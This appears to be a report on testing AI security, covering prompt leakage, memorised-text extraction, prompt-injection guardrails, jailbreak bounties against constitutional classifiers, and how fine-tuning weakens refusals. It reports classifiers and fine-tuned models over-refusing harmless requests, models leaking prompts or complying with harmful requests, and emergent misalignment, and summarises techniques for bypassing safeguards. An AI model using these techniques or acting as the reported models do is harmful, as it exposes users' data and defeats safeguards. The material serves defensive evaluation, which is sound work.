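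With GPT-5.1 and a collection of company emails, the best attack fetched 85.7% of the maximum possible with 200 queries, and 99.0% of its queries made the model repeat text. Multiplying these two rates gives 84.8%, close to the 83.2% that the attack leaked. Another attack fetched 57.6%, but only 4.0% of its queries made the model repeat anything, and it leaked 3.3%. The fetched and leaked percentages are shares of the 200-query maximum, not of the whole collection, so an attacker with more queries could take more.

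The order was reversed on DeepSeek-V3, where the attack that had leaked 83.2% from GPT-5.1 leaked only 6.8%, and the one that had leaked 3.3% leaked 64.4%. Testing with only one attack could therefore make either model look safe.

### How often system prompts leak

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They chose applications for popularity and a spread of categories and functions, then sent each one a set of attack queries from public security communities, ten times each.

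The researchers did not know the real prompts, so they asked developers to confirm leaks where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten replies to a query were consistent in content and two researchers independently agreed. By these criteria, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked their system prompts, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% depending on the platform.

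About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to disclose the prompt. Such instructions therefore often fail, but how much they help is unknown because nobody could read the prompts of the applications that did not leak.

Yang and colleagues tested defences separately, on three small open models. A language model scored how much of the prompt each attack revealed, from 1 to 10, and how useful the defended system remained.

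| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or decoy text in the prompt | 5.3 to 7.1 | 6.0 to 7.6 |
| Learned numbers in place of the written prompt | 1.1 to 2.0 | 4.0 to 5.3 |
| Written prompt plus learned numbers that strengthen a defensive instruction | 1.4 to 2.1 | 6.3 to 7.1 |

The researchers developed the third method themselves. It was less effective when an attacker could keep the queries whose outputs came closest to the true prompt, although those outputs were mostly paraphrases. Real attackers could not make this comparison because they would not have the true prompt.

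In a November 2026 study, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested models instead of products. They gave 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. It succeeded at least once with 296 models, or 82%. A single request to translate the instructions was enough to get the code from 116 of them.

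Another 17 entries could not be tested, some because they handled only audio. The remaining 50, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT-6 models, did not reveal the code. Late in the project, about 2,700 further conversations, mostly with models that had not yet revealed the code, produced only one more code.

The two headline rates are similar, but they measure different things.

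| | Yang and colleagues | Zoppi Serpa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An application that people use | A model in a catalogue |
| Secret | The developer's own prompt | A planted code with no meaning |
| Leak | Consistent content in most repeats, or the developer's confirmation | The exact code, once |
| Attacker | A fixed set of known queries | An adaptive agent that moved on after each success |
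| Rate | 89% | 82% |

The first rate is the share of popular applications that reliably reveal their instructions under known attacks. It may include some false leaks, since a model could invent the same plausible prompt several times. The second is the share of catalogue entries that failed at least once against a persistent attacker. It contains no false leaks, but it misses partial and encoded ones, and it gives an obscure role-play model the same weight as GPT-6. Neither rate predicts how the insurer's assistant would do, though the second study suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

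### Does a leaked system prompt matter?

Many security specialists think a leaked system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. OWASP's 2025 guidance, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote, warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". On this view, developers should move any passwords out of the prompt and have software enforce the important limits, so that a leak reveals little.

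The opposing argument is that real prompts usually contain sensitive information. Every leaked prompt in Yang and colleagues' study revealed how the application worked, which could let a competitor copy it. About 5% described internal workflows, 4.7% included material from private documents, and 1.6%, or about 17 applications, contained credentials such as access keys. One travel planner's prompt contained an access key for a paid mapping service. When the researchers reported the leaks, Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four companies gave no formal rating.

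A leaked prompt can also help with a later attack. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use what the prompt revealed to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. Participants in the 2026 injection competition already knew which tool call to aim for, and a leaked prompt could give an outsider the same information. It is unknown how much this raises the success rate. Yang and colleagues did not measure how useful the leaked prompts were to attackers, and leave that for future work.

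In its prompt, the insurer tells the model to look up only the current customer's claims, and anyone who reads this may guess that nothing else prevents wider access. The first argument is right about the repair, because hiding that sentence would leave the claims tool just as open. But developers sometimes put secrets in prompts, so testing for prompt leaks is still worthwhile, and a tester should rate each leak by what it exposes. The insurer could also measure how much the prompt helps attackers by giving the full text to one group of testers and nothing to another, then comparing their success rates.

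### Text memorised in training

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that commercial models memorise long texts. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Two models complied at once, while the other two refused until the researchers had tried many random variations of the request.

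Researchers recovered 95.8% of the text of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. In most other experiments, they recovered 10% or less. The settings differed by model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four models, all of which are now old. The results show that refusal training can hide memorised text without removing it.

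Such results depend on how long a match must be to count. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can arise by chance. Cooper applies this standard to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That paper counted matches of only five words and pooled them from 100 attempts at each excerpt. Its prompts included detailed summaries that sometimes repeated the book's own phrases. It also lacked a control, such as running the same procedure on a book the model could not have seen.

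Cooper co-wrote the competing book study, but these objections concern the method and seem sound. They apply to the headline percentage, but Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

A 37-word minimum is no use for a phone number or a customer's name. For short secrets, testers can plant canaries in the training data and compare how likely the model finds the true value and the alternatives. If the true value ranks r-th among N candidates, its exposure is

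exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, the code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, and the code ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used this measure at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned a model on bank customers' queries, 64 of which had an added name and four-digit code, and trained it to include the code in its answer. They trained one version with the code visible in the query and another with it blacked out, then tested both with the code hidden.

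The typical canary reached the maximum exposure after 16 appearances when training had hidden the code. When training had shown it, typical exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the query instead of remembering it. At a constant learning rate, eight appearances gave a typical exposure of 3.7 if they came early in training and the maximum if they came late. If the insurer fine-tuned a model on old support emails, its canaries would have to appear in the same places and about as often as real customer details, or the test could make the model seem safer than it is.

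Details can also leak when the model never has to output them in training. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital records to write follow-up plans, which did not require patients' names. They then gave the models the text before a name and the name's first letter. A model with 1 billion parameters completed names correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, though these included only 15 different names both before and after. For a related model with 8 billion parameters, the number of correct completions fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

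Some of these correct answers must be guesses, since the models gave them before seeing the records. The insurer should therefore run the same probes on the model before and after fine-tuning, and treat a name as a likely leak only if the original model could not supply it.

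## How are guardrails tested?

Testers can usually switch a guardrail off or test it by itself, but its score in isolation poorly predicts how many attacks the whole system stops.

### What each guardrail can check

| Position | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The user's message or an incoming email | Instructions in documents and tool results, which arrive later |
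| At retrieval | Each passage, before it enters the model's input | Instructions that read like ordinary advice |
| Inside the model | The model's internal activity, using a small classifier called a probe | Attacks that leave this activity looking normal |
| After the model | The reply | Harm that is recognisable only alongside the request, and actions already taken |
| Around the tools | Each proposed tool call | Harmful calls that look routine |

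If a repair firm plants an instruction in a claim record, the insurer's chat filter never receives it, because the claims tool fetches the record after the filter has run. A filter on the reply could stop the assistant from sending someone else's details to a customer, but it couldn't prevent the assistant from opening a false ticket earlier in the same task. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a hosted model usually doesn't have.

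Testers can measure how much a guardrail contributes at each point in a system by removing one at a time. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a system that runs the same check at six points, including on tool results and stored memory. On two open models, removing the check on the user's input raised the attack success rate almost to its undefended level, while removing other checks had little effect. The result depends on the route the attacks took, so the insurer would need to repeat the test with attacks planted in emails and claim records.

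### Testing the filter, then the whole system

Three measures describe a guardrail's performance:

detection rate = malicious inputs blocked ÷ all malicious inputs

false-positive rate = harmless inputs blocked ÷ all harmless inputs

end-to-end ASR = attacks that succeed against the whole system ÷ all attacks

An attack that passes an input filter does harm only if the model also acts on it. For a system with one such filter, therefore,

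end-to-end ASR = (1 − detection rate) × share of unblocked attacks that the model acts on

Testing the filter and the model separately doesn't show how often an attack gets past both. Suppose the insurer's mail filter blocks 900 of 1,000 malicious emails, and the assistant obeys 200 of the same 1,000 when the filter is off. If the failures were unrelated, about 20 emails would get past both. But the assistant might obey all of the 100 emails that get past the filter, or none of them. The end-to-end rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so the testers have to send the emails through the complete system to measure it.

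Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a large gap between how many attack prompts a guardrail blocks and how many successful attacks it prevents. They sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-2-7b, an older open model, behind different guardrails. One probe blocked 514 of the prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. A filter that looks for unusual strings of text blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked, so a buyer who compared detection rates would have chosen the less useful guardrail.

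Some studies define "detection rate" differently. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as 100% minus the attack success rate. The paper's chatbot therefore has a detection rate of 28.6% even with every guardrail switched off and nothing in place to detect attacks.

### What a false-positive rate costs

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 (0.1%) of them malicious, and its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in eleven blocked requests is an attack.

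Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the software blocks a request. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more requests from honest users. The figures below are invented but show a typical pattern.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
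| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 99 | 1 | 9,990 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops four more attacks a day and blocks about 9,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 2,250 for each extra attack stopped. That could be reasonable if one successful attack would be catastrophic and blocked users could rephrase their requests. It would be clearly unreasonable for a shop's chatbot that can at worst say something rude. The missed attacks in the table may also do no harm, since the model itself may refuse them.

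A false-positive rate depends on which harmless requests the testers use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable filter to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. They then tried 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Vicuna-7B, their main test model, refused 8 of these with no guardrail, but 26 went unanswered with one of the filters in place. An insurer's customers write about fires, injuries and theft, so a filter tuned on general instructions could block a far higher share of their messages than its published rate.

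The insurer can better estimate the filter's false-positive rate with a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real traffic but blocks nothing. If attacks are rare, the share of traffic it flags will be close to that rate. Staff can then read a sample of the flagged messages to see which customers it would have blocked.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Using a fixed set of stored attacks makes it easy to compare versions of a guardrail. But the guardrail's developers may have trained it on similar attacks, and a stored attack can't change after the guardrail blocks it.

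Testers run the attack loop described earlier with the guardrail in place, so that the attacker can adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, found that adaptive attacks bypassed most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them.

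Even an adaptive test covers only the kind of attacker it uses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model, a language model trained to classify requests and replies, against two automated attackers. The first succeeded in 3% of attempts and the second in 19%, even though the second made about a thirtieth as many tries per goal. The first assembled its prompts from stock sentences, which the guard model usually flagged as an attack, while the second rewrote the request itself. If the researchers had used only the first attacker, they would have greatly overrated the guard model.

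A report on an adaptive test should therefore state what the attackers knew about the guardrail, along with the details that any attack success rate needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out a broader procedure in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Developers first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then list the safeguards they plan to use. They gather evidence from red teaming, fixed data sets and automated attacks, testing parts of the system, the whole system or both. They also plan regular reassessments, and finally decide whether all this justifies relying on the safeguards. AISI recommends that third parties collect or check the evidence.

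The procedure doesn't set a pass mark. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Some of the most detailed public results come from Anthropic's filters, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models used it to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and another that checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

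The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let it keep sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. Testers should therefore check both that the classifier is accurate and that a block stops the output.

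The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons alone. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks that differed from its training examples, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that model's, and it added 23.7% to computing costs. But human attackers never targeted this version, so the study showed resistance to people only in the prototype.

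Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None, and no safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model's rate is low, probably because participants changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters. In this comparison, the classifiers provided most of the protection against these prompts. But the prompts were fixed, and attackers facing only the input classifier might have written different ones.

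Anthropic's later summary of its next-generation constitutional classifiers reports that a bug bounty on the first system uncovered one universal jailbreak. Further testing found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that produced it. To reduce compute, they later added a lightweight first check that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. In the final system, this check is a probe that passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

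Participants again looked for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
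| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The later systems clearly use less computation, though some of the reduction comes from newer models and more efficient software. The improvement in security is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust, with about 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the system in the first row. But they found only one vulnerability in the final system, so even if all the attempts were independent, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the first system's rate. The questions, payments and protected models also changed between rounds.

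No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage version either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Further testing could likewise find one for the final system.

The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment. At that rate, a service with 100,000 requests a day would refuse about 50 of them. This is well below the earlier 0.38%, but the new design probably explains little of the difference, since Anthropic's rebuild of the old design refused only 0.073%. The average can also hide higher refusal rates for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more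 often than the external classifiers did.

These classifiers screen for a narrow range of dangerous knowledge. An email that makes the insurer's assistant open a false ticket contains no such knowledge, so the results don't show how well a filter would stop such an email.

### Three layers around a retrieval chatbot

Ahmed and colleagues tested guardrails against a problem closer to the insurer's. Their customer-support chatbot retrieved passages from 500 documents, and attackers could write to it directly or plant text in a document. The first guardrail layer screens the user's message. The second scans retrieved passages, labels each part of the model's input by source, and adds an instruction that retrieved text must not override the operator. The third checks the reply for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's role.

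The researchers sent 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries through every combination, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives averages across the three models.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Retrieval and labelling | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and retrieval | 31.5% | 5.8% |
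| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Retrieval and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones, but their figures contradict this. Separately, the layers reduce the attack success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, but together they reduce it by only 60.1. The sum is the wrong comparison anyway, because it counts an attack twice if two layers can each stop it. If each layer had stopped the same share of attacks regardless of the others, the success rate with all three would have been about 17%. The measured rate is lower, at 11.3%, so the layers do seem to complement each other on these attacks.

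The false-positive rate is less believable. Ahmed and colleagues say it fell to 4.8% because the second layer left fewer injections for the third to catch, but false positives are harmless queries, which contain no injections. The input filter alone wrongly blocked 5.1%, and because it runs first, later layers should not let any of those queries through. Even a rate of 4.8% would mean blocking about 4,800 legitimate requests a day in the example above.

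The attacks were also fixed, single messages from an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. Some were machine-written paraphrases of others, so versions of the same attack may have been in both the filter's training data and the test. An adaptive attacker would probably do better than 11.3%, though the study doesn't indicate how much better.

### Do layers fail together?

The case for layers rests on multiplication. If two filters miss attacks with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss an attack with probability m₁m₂. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula:

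joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. When ρ is zero, the second term disappears. The higher ρ is, the more often the second filter misses the same attacks as the first.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often guardrails that check an agent's tool calls miss the same actions. Two language models from the same company, acting as judges, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing judges from different companies helped only slightly.

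Combining a judge with 174 fixed rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang doesn't claim that they are independent, because there was too little data to establish it. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which the rules weren't written to cover. Nobody was trying to evade the rules or the judge in these tests. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

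Improving one layer may not improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Miss rates also depend on whether testers count referring an action to staff as catching it. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted and 9.8% if they didn't. The insurer should use the higher figure unless someone is available to review referred actions before they run.

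Layers can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six guardrails around Vicuna-7B. Based on tests of each guardrail alone, they would have expected 47% of attacks to get through, but 57% did. That was only modestly better than the 65% for the best of the six alone. When they added the guard model, 2% got through, but the guard model alone had let through only 3%.

With all seven guardrails running, the system failed to answer 83 of 100 harmless prompts. Based on separate tests of each guardrail, the expected number was 60. The other 23 were prompts that the system hadn't refused with any single guardrail. Some guardrails rewrote the model's input or added instructions to it, which changed what the model and the later checks received. The model was old and small and had unusually many guardrails, but the results show why adding up separate tests can give a total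 that is too high or too low.

The objection to layers is therefore strongest when the layers are similar, such as two language models reading the same text. Layers that work differently have performed better. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with external classifiers and found that its scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone.

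The permission check suggested earlier for the claims tool would protect the insurer more than adding a second language model to read the same messages. But the check wouldn't stop an email from getting a fraudster's bank details into a ticket, because the assistant is allowed to open tickets. Preventing that requires a different safeguard, such as having staff call the number already on file to confirm new details.

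## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, even if nothing in the training examples is harmful. The size of the effect varies with the model, the data and the random choices during training. So a company that fine-tunes a model can't rely on safety results published for the original.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

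A model has no separate component for refusing. The same parameters produce its refusals and its answers about delivery times. During fine-tuning, software takes a request x and a target answer y, and adjusts the parameters θ to make that answer more likely. It reduces the loss

L(θ) = −average of log p_θ(y | x)

in repeated small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient, ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. If every example pairs a customer's question with a helpful answer, nothing in this loss measures whether the model still refuses to help with a crime. Training can therefore weaken refusals while the loss keeps improving.

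In an early demonstration, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned two now-old models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent them 330 harmful instructions. The share of replies given the judge's highest harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Higher learning rates generally weakened the safeguards more.

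A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning might have lost the ability to distinguish them from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less often. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 versions of eight open models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. They trained probes on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the reply begins, the probes typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

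The probes had an easy task, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. They were less accurate on requests from other sources, even in the original models. Probes also can't establish that the model uses the information they find. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They copied internal activity between a safe model and its fine-tuned version, and found that the final layers had the most control over whether the model refused. A few safety examples also restored the refusals, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased the model's knowledge of what is harmful.

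The damage may not build up evenly. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful answers to find the direction in which its parameters moved, then tracked movement in that direction during harmless fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then fell sharply to below 1. Cao and colleagues saw a faster start, as harmful compliance typically rose by 9 percentage points within 25 training steps and by 22 points within 200. Testers therefore can't safely predict the effect of a full run from a short trial.

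### Two small models and five random seeds

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how repeatable these results are. The researchers, from Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and saved the model after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. A judge counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each saved version fulfilled.

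Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase differed between seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap comes from randomness in generating the replies. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also varied, generally more than repeated tests of the original.

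Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. This did far less damage than fine-tuning on the datasets' answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than the original after one epoch, but slightly less safe by the end. Because the fine-tuning process was the same, the new content or format of the datasets' answers is probably the main cause of the harm.

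The mathematics suggests the same thing. If y is drawn at random from the model's own distribution, the average gradient is zero:

Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇log p_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

At the start of training, the parameter adjustments from the model's own answers therefore tend to cancel out. Answers written by somebody else consistently shift the parameters in one direction. The cancellation is only approximate for a finite set of answers, and it weakens as the model repeatedly trains on the same set.

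The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to versions without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the models rarely refused requests to begin with, and some of the rise may have come from learning to answer requests in general. Training a model on its own answers would teach it much less about how to do that, which could also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of training data.

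GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. But when the fine-tuned model complied, some of its replies were abusive in a way the researchers had not seen from the original.

### A later study finds recovery

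A year later, researchers at the same council tested a wider range of training data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of four models on five datasets. For four of the datasets, a program could check whether the model had learned the task. The researchers used four training configurations, saved each model after every epoch for five epochs, and tested it with 1,840 unsafe prompts.

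Safety usually fell during the first or second epoch and then improved. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than at the start. The table shows the share of replies judged harmful for the version of each model that was most accurate at its task.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
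| School maths problems | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The two largest figures, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, are probably misleading. Models trained to answer with one letter also gave one-letter replies to unsafe prompts. These replies can't help anyone commit a crime, but the judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of them unsafe.

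Vishnubhotla and colleagues detected such replies by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to another language model, in this case GPT-2. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

The share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful rose with perplexity. Perplexity is only a rough check, because fluent but irrelevant text can have low perplexity.

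Even when replies were coherent, whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model safer or less safe could depend on the test and the judge. After training on maths problems, Llama 8B was much less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. When Llama 1B was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer replies as harmful after the fifth epoch than after the first, but a second judge found that the model fulfilled more of the requests. Both could be right, because a reply can go along with a request without containing anything dangerous.

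### Where the Canadian studies agree and clash

In both studies, the smallest Llama model became less safe, and small changes in method could alter the result. With longer training, Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness kept rising or stayed high, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually found that safety recovered.

The choice of judge explains some of this disagreement. With its second judge, the same one Fraser and colleagues had used, the later study also found that the small Llama model fulfilled more requests as training on Alpaca went on. The starting models may also have differed, as explained above.

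Training data is another likely reason. Fraser and colleagues used only general instructions, while most of the later study's datasets taught a specific task. Cao and colleagues compared these two kinds of data directly, counting refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Across seven of their models, with three seeds each, the general instruction dataset Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and Dolly, another general instruction dataset, did so in 18. Maths and medical questions mostly had little effect, but the maths problems raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

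Task-specific data is not reliably safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same maths problems made Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, although the model kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. Differences in training settings or safety tests might explain this, but nobody has isolated the cause. The recovery in later epochs is also unexplained. The type of data can't fully account for it, because it appeared in Llama 8B even with Alpaca.

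### Fine-tuned models that people share

Many companies download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) compared publicly shared models with the instruction-tuned originals on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the average change in score, out of 100. Negative numbers mean the shared models did worse.

| Original model | Shared models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
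|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

General ability fell in every group, while safety changed less consistently. The main fault of the small Qwen models was refusing harmless requests, which a buyer who tested only harmful requests would have missed. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B-FC, scored 18 points better than the original on harmful requests and 30 points worse on harmless ones. It refused more requests of both kinds and was no better at telling them apart.

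Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some that their makers had trained to be unsafe, so these averages don't describe shared models as a whole. One of the eight models in the first row is the Llama model before instruction tuning, not a fine-tuned version of the original. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to 3.1. The scores are also imprecise, since the three judges all agreed on only 22% of replies.

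### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave some users dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to programming. This goes beyond a loss of refusals, because the model can give harmful answers to innocent questions.

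In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

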